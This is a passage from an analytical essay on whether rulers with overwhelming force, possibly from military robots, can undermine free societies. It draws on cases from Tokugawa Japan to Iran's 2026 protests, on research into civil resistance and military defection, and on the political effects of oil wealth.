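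Ticchi and Vindigni treat Prussia as their case of a severe threat. It had enemies on several sides and few natural borders, so, they argue, its people could trust the government to go on rewarding them. But nobody has measured the threat separately from the result it is supposed to explain. France faced Germany across a shared border, yet by their own account it adopted mass conscription and a democratic constitution at about the same time, in the 1870s. Bismarck, the chancellor who introduced the insurance schemes, also hoped they would draw workers away from the socialists.

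Later dictatorships conscripted on an even larger scale. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany fought each other with millions of conscripts, and Communist China introduced universal conscription in 1953. Reason's *Marxists* (1985) reports a study of full-time soldiers per 1,000 people in Marxist and other countries, and concludes that the structure of a regime determines the size of its army. If that is right, Andreski's ratio may often result from politics rather than shape it. A ruler who needs millions of soldiers can also make them fight without giving them rights, through means such as propaganda, secret police and the threat of execution.

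Democracies have stopped needing mass armies without becoming dictatorships. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973. The United States had lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because men that age could be drafted to fight in Vietnam, and 18-year-olds kept the vote after the draft ended. Costa Rica has remained a democracy since abolishing its army in 1948, although Ticchi and Vindigni attribute the weakness of democracy in Latin America partly to the region's lack of large wars.

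Orwell's rule was also a poor guide to the political effects of the atomic bomb. He thought the bomb might rob "the exploited classes and peoples of all power to revolt" because it was so costly and difficult to make. But in the following decades dozens of colonies became independent, some after guerrilla wars, and the share of countries that were democracies rose sharply after 1989. Rulers have little use for a bomb that destroys the cities they govern, so it never became the dominant weapon in disputes with their subjects.

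The historical record gives the theory some support as an explanation of how particular groups won rights. Rulers who urgently needed rowers, riflemen or factory workers sometimes gave them political power in return for their help. The theory is much worse at predicting what happens once the need has passed, which is what matters for a free society that already exists. However, the evidence from countries that ended conscription covers only fifty years, and those countries were rich, mostly well-established democracies.

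### Do robots end the pattern?

In his slides *Democracy and Robots*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that ordinary people gained influence in modern times because their labour became more expensive and harder to seize by force. He expects automation in factories and armies to reverse this by making people less valuable as workers and soldiers. He makes an exception for knowledge work, which he thinks governments have to encourage with rewards because they cannot coerce it.

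*War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) begins with an attack near the Ukrainian town of Lyptsi in December 2024. Ukrainian soldiers used armed ground vehicles and drones to overrun Russian positions and clear mines, with no soldiers of their own on the battlefield. Severini argues that states have relied on their citizens' capacity to fight, which citizens could withdraw by dodging the draft, deserting or mutinying. As machines take over, he expects this leverage to pass to the companies that make them. He points to Elon Musk, who refused to let Ukraine use his Starlink satellite network in waters near Crimea. He also doubts that a government could solve the problem by nationalising such companies, because their value lies in skilled staff who might leave.

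Severini accepts that human soldiers are still more versatile than robots, that jamming disrupts most systems, and that full autonomy has only begun to affect strategy. His main example, Lyptsi, also shows how much armies still need people. Soldiers controlled the machines there from a distance, and Ukraine turned to robots because it was desperately short of men, a shortage that would hardly matter if infantry had become unnecessary.

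Those who supply military force have sometimes ended up ruling, but not always. Francesco Sforza, a mercenary commander in Italy, made himself duke of Milan in 1450. The Krupp company made much of Germany's artillery and grew rich from it, but never governed the country. Sforza had soldiers who would follow him against his employers, whereas Krupp supplied guns to an army it did not command. A company that could switch off a government's weapons during a war would have more control over military force than Krupp had, but less than Sforza.

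Severini also accepts that nuclear weapons, computers and precision targeting had reduced the advantage of mass armies before robots arrived, and the figures collected by Onorato and colleagues put the turning point at around 1970. If citizens' rights depended on the state's need for millions of them as soldiers, those rights should have been weakening in Britain and the United States for half a century before the attack at Lyptsi. A defender of his argument can reply that professional armies still consist of citizens, who can refuse an order to fire on other citizens, and that only a largely robotic force would replace those soldiers.

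## What happened where rulers had force their subjects could not match?

Many governments had overwhelming force long before armed robots existed, though all of them needed people to apply it. This section compares Japan after 1588, colonial Sudan, East Germany, China, Iran and Syria, where the gap in force was plain but the outcomes differed widely. The comparison covers what only the rulers had, what resistance remained possible, what the government did with its advantage, and what ended its rule or kept it in place.

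### Japan after the sword hunt

Villagers in sixteenth-century Japan often owned weapons. Leagues of peasants, minor warriors and Buddhist priests fought the great lords, and one league controlled the province of Kaga for nearly a century. The warlord Oda Nobunaga had defeated the most powerful leagues by the early 1580s. In 1588 his successor, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, ordered farmers throughout the country to hand in their swords, spears, bows and guns. He promised to use the metal for nails and bolts in a temple to the Buddha, but he also admitted that armed farmers were more likely to pay their taxes late and to rebel. In 1591 he forbade warriors to become farmers or merchants, and farmers to leave their fields for other work. Hideyoshi had himself risen from a humble family by fighting, and his orders closed that route to others.

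The sword hunt left the samurai, the warrior class, with the only trained armies, but not all the weapons. Many villages kept guns to scare off wild boar. According to the historian David Howell, farmers treated these guns as tools and rarely used them against officials, even during protests.

Armed revolt was still possible but close to hopeless. In December 1637 peasants and masterless samurai, many of them Christians, rebelled on the Shimabara peninsula, and about 1,000 of them beat a force of 400 at the village of Fukae. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that had ruled Japan since 1603, sent more than 100,000 men. They besieged the rebels in a disused castle and killed almost everyone inside, probably between 27,000 and 37,000 people. The shogunate also executed the local lord, because his misrule had helped cause the revolt.

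Farmers did better when they stopped short of war. They petitioned, marched on castles or abandoned their fields. Because a lord lived on rice that only farmers could grow, he would often cut a tax or dismiss an official, though he would then execute the leaders of the protest. For more than two centuries, such bargaining won farmers relief from particular burdens but never a share in government.

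American warships exposed the shogunate's weakness in the 1850s, and in 1868 other samurai, from the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew it with armies carrying modern rifles. Only about one person in a hundred could vote in Japan's first national election, in 1890.

This long period without political rights fits the argument about power imbalances fairly well. But Nobunaga had beaten the strongest leagues before Hideyoshi disarmed the villages, so the sword hunt protected an earlier military victory.

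### Omdurman and the end of colonial rule

On 2 September 1898, at Omdurman in Sudan, the British general Herbert Kitchener fought the army of the Mahdist state, an Islamic state that had taken Khartoum in 1885. He had about 25,800 men, with artillery, gunboats on the Nile and Maxim guns, the first fully automatic machine guns. The Mahdists had between 35,000 and 50,000 men, most of them with spears, swords or old rifles. Kitchener's side had 47 or 48 dead and 382 wounded. About 12,000 Mahdists died, some 250 for every soldier Kitchener lost, while 13,000 were wounded and 5,000 were captured.

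The gap had widened quickly. At Tamai in 1884, a British force with six early machine guns had also beaten a Mahdist army, but 111 of its men died, compared with 2,000 Mahdists. In the last battle of the war, in November 1899, the winning side lost three men.

More than two thirds of Kitchener's army were Egyptian or Sudanese. Britain then governed Sudan, nominally together with Egypt, through fewer than 200 senior British administrators at a time and many more Sudanese soldiers, clerks and chiefs. It no longer made sense to resist in a pitched battle, but people who worked for the government could still refuse to work. Sudanese soldiers mutinied in Khartoum in 1924, and British troops put down the mutiny. Railway workers went on strike in the 1940s.

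Sudan became independent on 1 January 1956. Britain by then had jet bombers and atomic weapons, so its advantage in firepower was greater than it had been at Omdurman. Britain left largely because Egypt's new military government had agreed in 1953 to let the Sudanese decide their own future, and Britain did not want to be the only obstacle.

Kenya is an even clearer example of military victory failing to secure political control. British forces had defeated the Mau Mau rebels by the end of 1956, but Kenya still became independent in 1963. Officials counted about 11,500 rebel dead, while the demographer John Blacker later estimated that the emergency caused around 50,000 extra deaths, half of them among children under ten. In India, the British had also begun to doubt the loyalty of the forces they relied on, especially after thousands of sailors in the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in February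 1946, eighteen months before independence.

Colonial cases may overstate how easily subjects can wear down a stronger state. A British governor who gave up a colony could go home to a pension, and British taxpayers were glad to stop paying for the troops. A dictator who gives up power in his own country has no such home to return to. White settlers in Rhodesia, who expected to lose far more than officials in London did, declared independence in 1965 to avoid majority rule and fought until 1979.

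### Beijing and Leipzig in 1989

In the spring of 1989 crowds occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing to demand political reform. The government declared martial law on 20 May and sent in troops, but residents blocked their lorries and argued with the soldiers, who withdrew. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men against the protesters and later went to prison.

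China's leaders replaced Xu and brought in perhaps 200,000 soldiers from across the country. On the night of 3 June, troops with tanks and assault rifles shot their way towards the square. Some units still hesitated, including the 28th Group Army, which halted among angry crowds west of the square the next day and abandoned many of its vehicles. A Chinese general reportedly said that 111 officers had seriously breached discipline and 1,400 soldiers had run away, which would be less than 1 per cent of the force.

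The death toll is still uncertain. The government reported 200 to 300 dead, including soldiers. The Tiananmen Mothers, a group of victims' relatives, have identified more than 200 of the dead by name, but this is a minimum because families risk punishment for coming forward. Most independent estimates lie between several hundred and about 3,000. A British diplomatic cable reported 10,000 dead, but on second-hand evidence.

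The Communist Party removed its general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, who had opposed martial law, and it still governs China. Xu's refusal did not save the protesters because the leaders could send other units. A ruler needs only enough obedient units for the task, and in a large army he can choose which ones to send.

East Germany's leaders publicly approved of the 1989 crackdown in Beijing, and that autumn they seemed ready to imitate it. Their secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers. The border was fortified, and about 340,000 Soviet soldiers were stationed in the country. Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising in 1953, in which at least 55 people died.

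Protest was still possible in Leipzig because the St Nicholas Church had held prayers for peace every Monday since 1982. People who wanted to demonstrate knew when and where to meet without anyone organising them, much as citizens in Fearon's model know the date of the next election. About 20,000 people marched on 2 October. The authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen for 9 October, and hospitals prepared to treat gunshot wounds.

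Some 70,000 people came. Six well-known residents, among them the conductor Kurt Masur and three local Communist Party secretaries, had written an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers broadcast across the city. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in the district, called East Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership, promised to call back. When no answer came and the crowd kept moving, Hackenberg and the police chief ordered their men to pull back. Krenz called later to approve the decision.

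The party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, nine days later. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and East Germans voted in a free election in March 1990.

The Stasi was well informed, having followed the prayer meetings for years, but no one in the East German government was willing to take responsibility for a massacre. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made clear that his troops would not rescue the government, so officials who gave an order to shoot might soon have had to answer for it. Thousands of East Germans were also leaving through Hungary, and shooting demonstrators would have given others another reason to leave. China's leaders did not depend on a foreign army and had already shown their officers what would happen to anyone who refused orders.

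Chance also affected the outcome. If Krenz had called back promptly with an order to stop the march, Hackenberg might have obeyed, and nobody knows whether the militiamen would have fired.

### Iran's two uprisings

In *Structural Opportunity and Perceived Opportunity in Social-Movement Theory*, Kurzman (1996) used accounts by participants and eyewitnesses to study Iran's 1979 revolution, and concluded that the monarchy was not vulnerable by several objective measures. Iranians nevertheless thought they could win, because they judged their chances by the strength of the opposition rather than by weakness in the state. The CIA, by contrast, expected in October 1978 that the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, would keep his throne for the foreseeable future. Kurzman points out that the shah fell a hundred days later.

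The shah of Iran had a large modern army, a feared secret police called SAVAK, and American support. His forces had suppressed big protests in 1963. On 8 September 1978 they fired on a crowd in Tehran's Jaleh Square and killed more than 100 people, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Protests in Iran 1979-2023*. Even so, protests had reached nearly every major city by December. Strikes, including one in the oil fields, cut off much of the state's income, and soldiers could not easily force people to do skilled work. *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran*, a Danny Reviews review of Kurzman's book on the revolution, includes the shah's illness and indecision among the reasons force failed.

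Iran's opposition leader, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, urged soldiers to desert, and his followers put flowers in the soldiers' rifles. The shah left the country on 16 January 1979, and the army declared itself neutral on 11 February. Some scholars credit the Marxist guerrillas who fought the last loyal units that month, but Small Wars Journal argues that Khomeini had already made the army collapse from within. The journal's explanation seems more likely, since lightly armed guerrillas could hardly have beaten an intact army in a few days.

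Khomeini's government later claimed 60,000 martyrs. Records compiled by its own Martyrs Foundation suggest that about 3,000 people died in the revolution.

The new rulers soon created the Revolutionary Guards, a separate armed force, to protect the regime. The Guards control the Basij, a volunteer militia. The Irish Times (2026) reports that the Guards have 125,000 members and the Basij 90,000 volunteers, plus hundreds of thousands of reservists. Nakhoul (2026), in *Why Iran’s clerical regime still holds as protests rage*, puts the combined strength of the two forces at close to a million.

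Protests over soaring prices began in Iran on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. Sato (2026), the UN's special rapporteur on the country, reports in *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran* that the authorities shut down nearly all telecommunications on 8 January, for about three weeks. Security forces fired vehicle-mounted machine guns and shot at unarmed crowds from rooftops. The shutdown cost some small firms that sold online as much as 80 or 90 per cent of their revenue, so the government was evidently willing to accept heavy economic losses to keep control. It also reportedly jammed the satellite internet service Starlink, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

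Counts of the dead differ enormously:

| Who gave the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iran's National Security Council, 22 January | 3,117 |
| HRANA, a human rights news agency, mid-February | 7,015 confirmed and 11,744 under review |
| British government bulletin, for mid-January | about 12,000 to 20,000 |
| Highest claims in the press | more than 30,000 |

The figures in the middle rows come from HRANA's *Day 50 of the Protests* and the *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*. Salari (2026) reported the highest figure in *Iran protests death toll could surpass 30,000, reports claim*. HRANA's count is the safest minimum, and Sato also calls it conservative. It includes 6,508 protesters and 214 members of the government's forces, a ratio of about thirty to one. Even by this count, the Islamic Republic killed roughly twice as many people in a few weeks as died in the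 whole revolution against the shah.

Iran's government had regained control by early February. RUSI's *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, from a British defence institute, found few credible signs of defection among senior commanders and little evidence that the government had needed its elite units. Iran's regular army has many conscripts, who might have been expected to sympathise with the protesters. Good Authority's *Why Iran’s conscript army didn’t side with protesters* (2026) explains that the government seemed reluctant to use this army against them and left most of the violence to the Basij. A few soldiers reportedly refused to fire, but relying on the Basij meant the government did not have to test the loyalty of the rest.

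The SAIS Observer's *Why the Iranian Protests Didn’t Topple the Regime (Yet)* (2026) adds that some police seemed ready to defect, but the opposition had no public plan to protect them or their families. Such a plan would have been hard to believe, because today's commanders know that Khomeini's followers executed many of the shah's generals after taking power. The Guards are also a major economic power, so their officers could lose their wealth as well as their lives.

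On 28 February American and Israeli air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and on 8 March a clerical assembly chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*. Age of Revolutions (2026), a site about the history of revolutions, argues that foreign powers gave the January uprising too little support and then attacked without a plan for what should follow. The regime survived. By November a committee of six men was making the main decisions, and loyalists had received rifles and basic training, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*. Economic output in the second quarter was 10 per cent lower than a year earlier, and oil exports in September were only about a sixth of their pre-war level. But the war had also strengthened patriotism, and the Basij held nightly rallies in the squares where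 protesters might have gathered.

### Thirteen years in Syria

Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, also had his forces fire on demonstrators when protests began in March 2011. Many soldiers defected, and some formed the Free Syrian Army that summer. Unlike in Iran in 2026, defection was extensive enough to start a war, but Assad kept the air force and the best armoured units, whose officers came largely from his own Alawite minority and feared what a victorious opposition might do to them.

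Syria's rebels got weapons from Turkey, the Gulf states and the United States. Assad's forces bombed and besieged the areas they held. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed between a few hundred and more than 1,400 people. By the summer of 2015 Assad had publicly admitted that his army was short of men. Iran and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah had already sent fighters to help him, and Russia sent its air force that September. Together they recovered most of the country's large cities.

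The UN's human rights office estimated that about 307,000 civilians died in the first ten years of Syria's civil war. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, which also counts combatants, puts the total since 2011 above 600,000.

Assad appeared to have won until 27 November 2024, when rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. They took Aleppo within days and Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Moscow. Russian aircraft bombed the rebels early in the offensive, but neither Russia nor Iran sent the forces that might have saved him. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. The Business Standard's *Authoritarian regimes collapse suddenly, but Iran is being held together* says that neither Tehran nor Moscow intervened, which is slightly too strong given the Russian bombing.

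Assad still had far more tanks and aircraft than the rebels. But his soldiers were poorly paid, and the 50 per cent rise he announced four days before he fell came too late. Many took off their uniforms and went home. Their unwillingness to fight is hard to separate from the loss of foreign help, because a soldier who expects no air support has less reason to hold his position. He has even less if he thinks the men beside him are about to leave. Soldiers therefore face a coordination problem much like that of protesters, which can cause an army to collapse quickly, as Assad's did in twelve days after holding together for thirteen years.

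### Why did some of these regimes fall?

The cases look like this side by side:

| Case | What only the rulers had | Resistance that remained | What the rulers did | What ended or preserved their rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1588–1868 | Trained armies | Petitions, marches, flight | Crushed revolts, sometimes cut taxes | Rival samurai overthrew them |
| Sudan, 1898–1956 | Machine guns, artillery, gunboats | Mutiny, strikes, party politics | Governed through local staff | Britain and Egypt agreed to leave |
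| China, 1989 | Tanks and troops from distant provinces | Occupying the square, blocking roads | Replaced a general, then fired | Enough units obeyed |
| East Germany, 1989 | Stasi, army, Soviet garrison | Weekly marches, emigration | Held fire | Lost Soviet backing |
| Iran, 1978–79 | Modern army, SAVAK | Strikes, marches, appeals to soldiers | Fired, but hesitantly | The army declared itself neutral |
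| Iran, 2026 | Guards, Basij, control of the internet | Mass protests | Killed thousands | The Guards and Basij stayed loyal |
| Syria, 2011–24 | Air force, heavy armour, chemical weapons | Armed revolt with foreign help | Bombed and besieged cities | The army gave up when allies did not come |

Superior weapons clearly helped unfree governments to last. In these cases, ordinary people never defeated forces that were loyal, well supplied and willing to shoot. Yet the shah and the East German leadership fell while they still had far more weapons than their opponents, because their forces would not use those weapons or nobody would order them to.

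Explaining a revolution's outcome by the army's loyalty is circular if that loyalty is judged only from the outcome. To be useful, the explanation has to predict which forces will stay loyal. These cases suggest that soldiers are more likely to shoot if they have little in common with the crowd and expect to suffer under a new government. Iran's Guards and Syria's Alawite officers fit that description, and the shah's conscripts did not. But Syria's army collapsed in 2024 even though some of its members had much to fear from a rebel victory. Larger statistical studies of defection offer a better test than these seven cases.

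Foreign support is also an incomplete explanation. East Germany and Assad's Syria fell soon after their patrons stopped protecting them. Iran's government survived in 2026 without comparable protection, even after two foreign powers killed its leader. Losing a patron seems most dangerous to a ruler who relied on foreign soldiers because he could not rely on his own.

Outsiders have also been bad at predicting which regimes would fall. The CIA was too confident in the shah, while many commentators in January 2026 doubted that the Islamic Republic would survive. Rulers have better information, but Assad is unlikely to have expected to lose Damascus in under two weeks. This uncertainty may restrain some rulers, since even a government that seems invincible cannot be sure its soldiers see it that way. It may equally lead a nervous ruler to open fire before the crowd grows.

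Nearly all these societies were unfree before the confrontation began. The Mahdist ruler whom Kitchener overthrew was an autocrat, and so was the shah. These cases can show how unfree rule survives, but not that a wide imbalance destroys existing free institutions. The Japanese leagues come closest to an exception, since some of them governed themselves before they lost their weapons, but priests and warriors influenced them and they had nothing like competitive elections.

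The fall of a stronger ruler usually didn't bring freedom either. Iran's revolution produced another dictatorship. Sudan's elected parliament lasted less than three years before the army seized power. East Germany did become a free society quickly, by joining West Germany, which already had courts, parties and a constitution that East Germans could adopt.

When China took over Hong Kong from Britain in 1997, the territory's people had an independent judiciary, a free press and a partly elected legislature, but no means of resisting the Chinese army. They kept most of these liberties for more than twenty years. In 2020, after huge protests the year before, Beijing imposed a national security law, and the authorities arrested opposition leaders and closed newspapers critical of the government without sending in the army. The imbalance of power made this possible, but it had been just as wide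 in 1997, so it does not explain why Beijing waited until 2020.

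## Why have free societies lasted when states already outgun their citizens?

Hong Kong kept most of its liberties for more than twenty years, even though its people could not have resisted China's army. Many countries have stayed free for far longer while their own armies were just as overwhelming. Their record is the strongest objection to the claim that a wide power imbalance undermines a free society.

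British soldiers first used tanks in battle in 1916, and by 1918 the great powers had thousands of military aircraft. Since then, civilians in a rich country have had no serious chance of defeating an army that stayed loyal to its government. Yet in *Professor Przeworski* (2026), an interview with Selcuk Gultasli, Przeworski noted that at least 13 countries have been democracies for 100 consecutive years. These countries kept holding elections as their armies acquired jets, helicopters and guided missiles.

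Freedom does not depend much on how well armed citizens are. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated in 2018 that American civilians owned about 120 guns per 100 people and Japanese civilians fewer than one, but voters in both countries can remove their governments. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives Denmark, Sweden and Norway the highest scores for liberal democracy, and all three have modern fighter aircraft that no citizen could shoot down.

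These countries have stayed free for generations even though their governments outgun their citizens, so something other than the balance of firepower must have restrained those governments. The original argument holds only if a still wider imbalance would remove that restraint too.

### Orders need people to carry them out

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and banned all political activity. Soldiers flew by helicopter to the National Assembly. Staff blocked the doors with furniture while a crowd gathered outside, and many of the soldiers moved slowly or stood about. Inside, 190 of the 300 members voted unanimously to end martial law. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out and that he did not do it. Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it, and the Constitutional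 Court removed him from office the following April.

Those soldiers could have emptied the building in minutes. But a president's order has to pass through ministers, generals and battalion commanders before anyone acts on it. Police must then make arrests, prosecutors bring charges and guards keep the prisoners in. If an order depends on five people, and each obeys nine times in ten, it is carried out only 59 per cent of the time.

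Real chains of command are less predictable than this. A ruler can replace an officer who refuses, as China's leaders did in 1989. Officers also watch one another, so one open refusal can make the next more likely.

### Unarmed campaigns since 1900

The best-known evidence on how often unarmed people defeat armed governments comes from a 2008 article by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth. *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to replace a regime, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a territory. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its goal within two years of ending and had clearly contributed to the result. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent.

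Stephan and Chenoweth estimated that nonviolent campaigns had about 46 times the odds of success when security forces defected on a large scale. With such defections, a campaign that would otherwise succeed once for every three failures would succeed about 15 times for every failure. This estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, so the true figure could be very different. According to an E-International Relations review of their later book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the effect was smaller, with defections raising the probability of success by 60 per cent.

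It is also hard to tell whether defections cause success, since soldiers may desert because they can see that the government is about to fall. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign only in its peak year, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot establish what caused what. Defections were also not always necessary. They occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, and the rest may have succeeded because officials or other civilians withdrew their support instead.

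Stephan and Chenoweth found no significant difference in how readily soldiers defected, although they had expected more defections when protesters were unarmed. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, suggest that earlier researchers had grouped together different kinds of disloyalty. In their data, nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides were more likely in violent campaigns. Soldiers who shirk may be as useless as deserters to a ruler who needs a square cleared quickly.

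### How reliable are the figures?

Researchers can easily overlook a nonviolent movement that police crushed in its first week, whereas a failed armed revolt usually leaves records of the fighting. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq listed 13 South American campaigns that he thought Chenoweth and Stephan had missed. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) re-ran the main analyses from their 2011 book and found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was, on average, enough to overturn the advantage of nonviolence. It also found that this advantage was not statistically significant in some of the book's models, although the printed table marked it as significant.

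*How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) concludes that comparisons across countries do not reliably show unarmed campaigns doing much better than armed ones. It adds that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. In April 2026, the website for Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) carried a new erratum and corrected tables.

These criticisms weaken the comparison between violent and nonviolent methods more than they weaken the point here, which is that dozens of governments with tanks have lost to people without them. But because some failed campaigns are missing from the data, the true success rate was probably below 53 per cent.

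The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has also fallen. Chenoweth told Epicenter, in *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, that about half had succeeded over the previous century but only 33 per cent in the eight years to 2017. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, by Chenoweth and Shay, dates the decline from 2001. Violent campaigns have done worse, with a success rate of 8 per cent since 2010, according to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*. Harvard's Ash Center, in *Nonviolent Action Lab*, reports that governments have defeated about 90 per cent of mass movements for democracy since 2010. This is much bleaker than Chenoweth's figure, perhaps partly because it leaves out campaigns with other aims, such as independence.

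Better weapons are unlikely to be the main reason for the decline in protesters' success rate, because governments already far outgunned protesters in the decades when protesters were winning. One possible reason, listed in Waging Nonviolence (2017), is that governments have become better at keeping their security forces loyal. Governments have also used lethal violence against a larger share of nonviolent campaigns, 92 per cent since 2007 compared with 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006, according to Peace Science Digest. Chenoweth and Shay find that incidental violence by people in mainly nonviolent campaigns has also become more common. Part of the decline may not be real, because anyone with a phone can now record a small failed protest that historians of the 1950s would never have heard of.

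### Two days in Nepal

Nepal's government fell in September 2025, five days after the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube. Young people angry about the ban and about corruption marched in Kathmandu on 8 September, and police shot at least 19 protesters dead. The government lifted the ban that night, but the next day crowds burned the parliament, the Supreme Court and the homes of politicians, and Oli resigned.

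More than 70 people died in the unrest. The army, which had roughly 95,000 soldiers, flew ministers to safety but did not fight to keep Oli in office. Its commander then negotiated with the protesters, some of whom had used the chat platform Discord to discuss who should govern. On 12 September Sushila Karki, a former chief justice and the favourite in a Discord poll, became interim prime minister and promised an election in March 2026.

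*Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, an article on recent youth protests, reports that campaigns in which young people made up more than half of the frontline participants were more than twice as likely to succeed as those in which they made up less than a tenth. Young people may have helped these campaigns succeed, or they may have joined campaigns that already looked promising.

Nepal's protesters could not have beaten the army, so the case supports the view that a state can use force only if people are willing to carry it out. But Oli led an elected government, and the protesters forced him out between elections. A credible threat of rebellion can frighten governments that follow the rules as well as those that break them. For three days, Nepal's generals also largely controlled the choice of who would govern.

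### Guards who could become rulers

Political scientists call it the "guardianship dilemma" that a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler with a small guard has a 10 per cent chance each year of falling to a revolt and a 2 per cent chance of falling to a coup. Doubling the guard cuts the risk of revolt to 3 per cent but raises the risk of a coup to 9 per cent. He is no safer than before, because his combined risk is still about 12 per cent, and most of it now comes from his guard instead of his people.

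The record suggests rulers are right to worry about this. The political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, or about two thirds, while popular uprisings removed 32. Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Bidner and colleagues cite this kind of evidence to justify leaving popular revolt out of their model. That choice now looks a little too strong, because Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found in 2014 that coups had become rarer since the Cold War and that revolts accounted for a growing share of dictators' falls. Coups and revolts can also be hard to separate. Egypt's generals pushed out Hosni Mubarak in 2011, but only after 18 days of protest.

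Rulers try to escape the dilemma by setting up rival forces to watch one another, or by appointing relatives and people from their own region as commanders. This can work well against unarmed opponents. According to *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, dictators with personal control of their security forces face fewer large nonviolent uprisings, and their forces are more likely to repress the uprisings that do occur. But an army built this way often fights badly against foreign enemies, because its officers were chosen for loyalty instead of skill.

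R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argued in 2015 that the usual account of the dilemma leaves out what happens after a coup. Suppose staying loyal is worth 30 to a general and ruling the country is worth 100. If a coup has an even chance of success and failure leaves him with nothing, he can expect 50 from attempting one, so he does. Now suppose the country also faces an enemy that a loyal army would certainly defeat, but that would have an even chance against a country weakened by a coup. The general can then expect only 25 from a coup, less than loyalty brings, so he stays loyal.

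McMahon and Slantchev were mainly concerned with threats to the state in general, but their reasoning also applies to a ruler who has made rebellion impossible. With no enemy left to fear, a general has more reason to seize power himself. A wide imbalance between the state and its citizens could therefore make the ruler's own guards more dangerous to him, unless machines replaced the guards.

An elected leader who uses the army to stay in office also risks being removed by it. In June 1973 Uruguay's elected president, Juan María Bordaberry, dissolved parliament with the help of the armed forces. Three years later the generals dismissed him. Leaders elsewhere may have learned from this, but Uruguayans lived under military rule until 1985. The risk of being removed gives a leader a reason to be careful with his generals, but they have no particular reason to care about elections because of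 it.

### Taxpayers and workers

Most rich governments depend on their citizens' work and taxes, which also pay for their soldiers. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Chenoweth's research indicates that boycotts and strikes often weaken a regime more than huge demonstrations do.

Oil states depend less on their citizens, so we can use them to test whether that dependence protects freedom. If it does, they should be less free than other equally rich countries.

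In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found this pattern in data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He proposed that citizens who pay little tax may demand less say in how the government spends its money, and that rulers can use oil revenue to buy support or pay for larger security forces. Saudi Arabia, near the bottom of the ranking by Nord and colleagues, fits all of these explanations.

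Oil states may be unfree for other reasons, however. Many are in the Middle East and share a similar history of foreign interference and royal rule. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by comparing each of 168 countries with its own past, going as far back as 1800. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until the 1970s. When they examined the period after governments nationalised the industry, oil did appear to hinder transitions to democracy.

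Smaller studies can isolate the effect of taxes more cleanly. Laura Paler ran an experiment with 1,863 people in Indonesia, describing the local budget to some as tax money and to others as money from outside sources. The tax group was more willing to monitor the government and to act against the incumbent. This supports the idea that taxpayers watch their governments more closely, but the political action in the experiment was signing a postcard in a quiet district, which demands much less of people than joining a general strike.

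This evidence suggests that oil money helps existing autocrats survive, but it is much weaker evidence that oil undermines established democracies. Norway already had strong parties, courts and unions when it discovered its big offshore fields in 1969, and it is still among the freest countries in the world. Venezuela, a democracy since 1958, lost its free institutions during an oil boom, but its two main parties had already lost much of their support when oil was cheap.

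### Wealth, norms and divided institutions

In the interview with Gultasli, Przeworski repeated his finding that no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976. He said the only exception since then was Thailand, where democracy fell at a slightly higher income. He was equally firm that wealth does not make a dictatorship more likely to become a democracy. China and Singapore have grown much richer without becoming democracies.

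Whether the rule has held depends on what counts as a democracy. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which publishes the report by Nord and colleagues, classed Hungary as an autocracy from 2020, when it was far richer than Argentina had been. V-Dem based this on the government's control over the media, the courts and the conditions of elections. Przeworski's test is only whether voters can remove their government by election. Hungarians did so in 2026, so by that test Hungary never stopped being a democracy.

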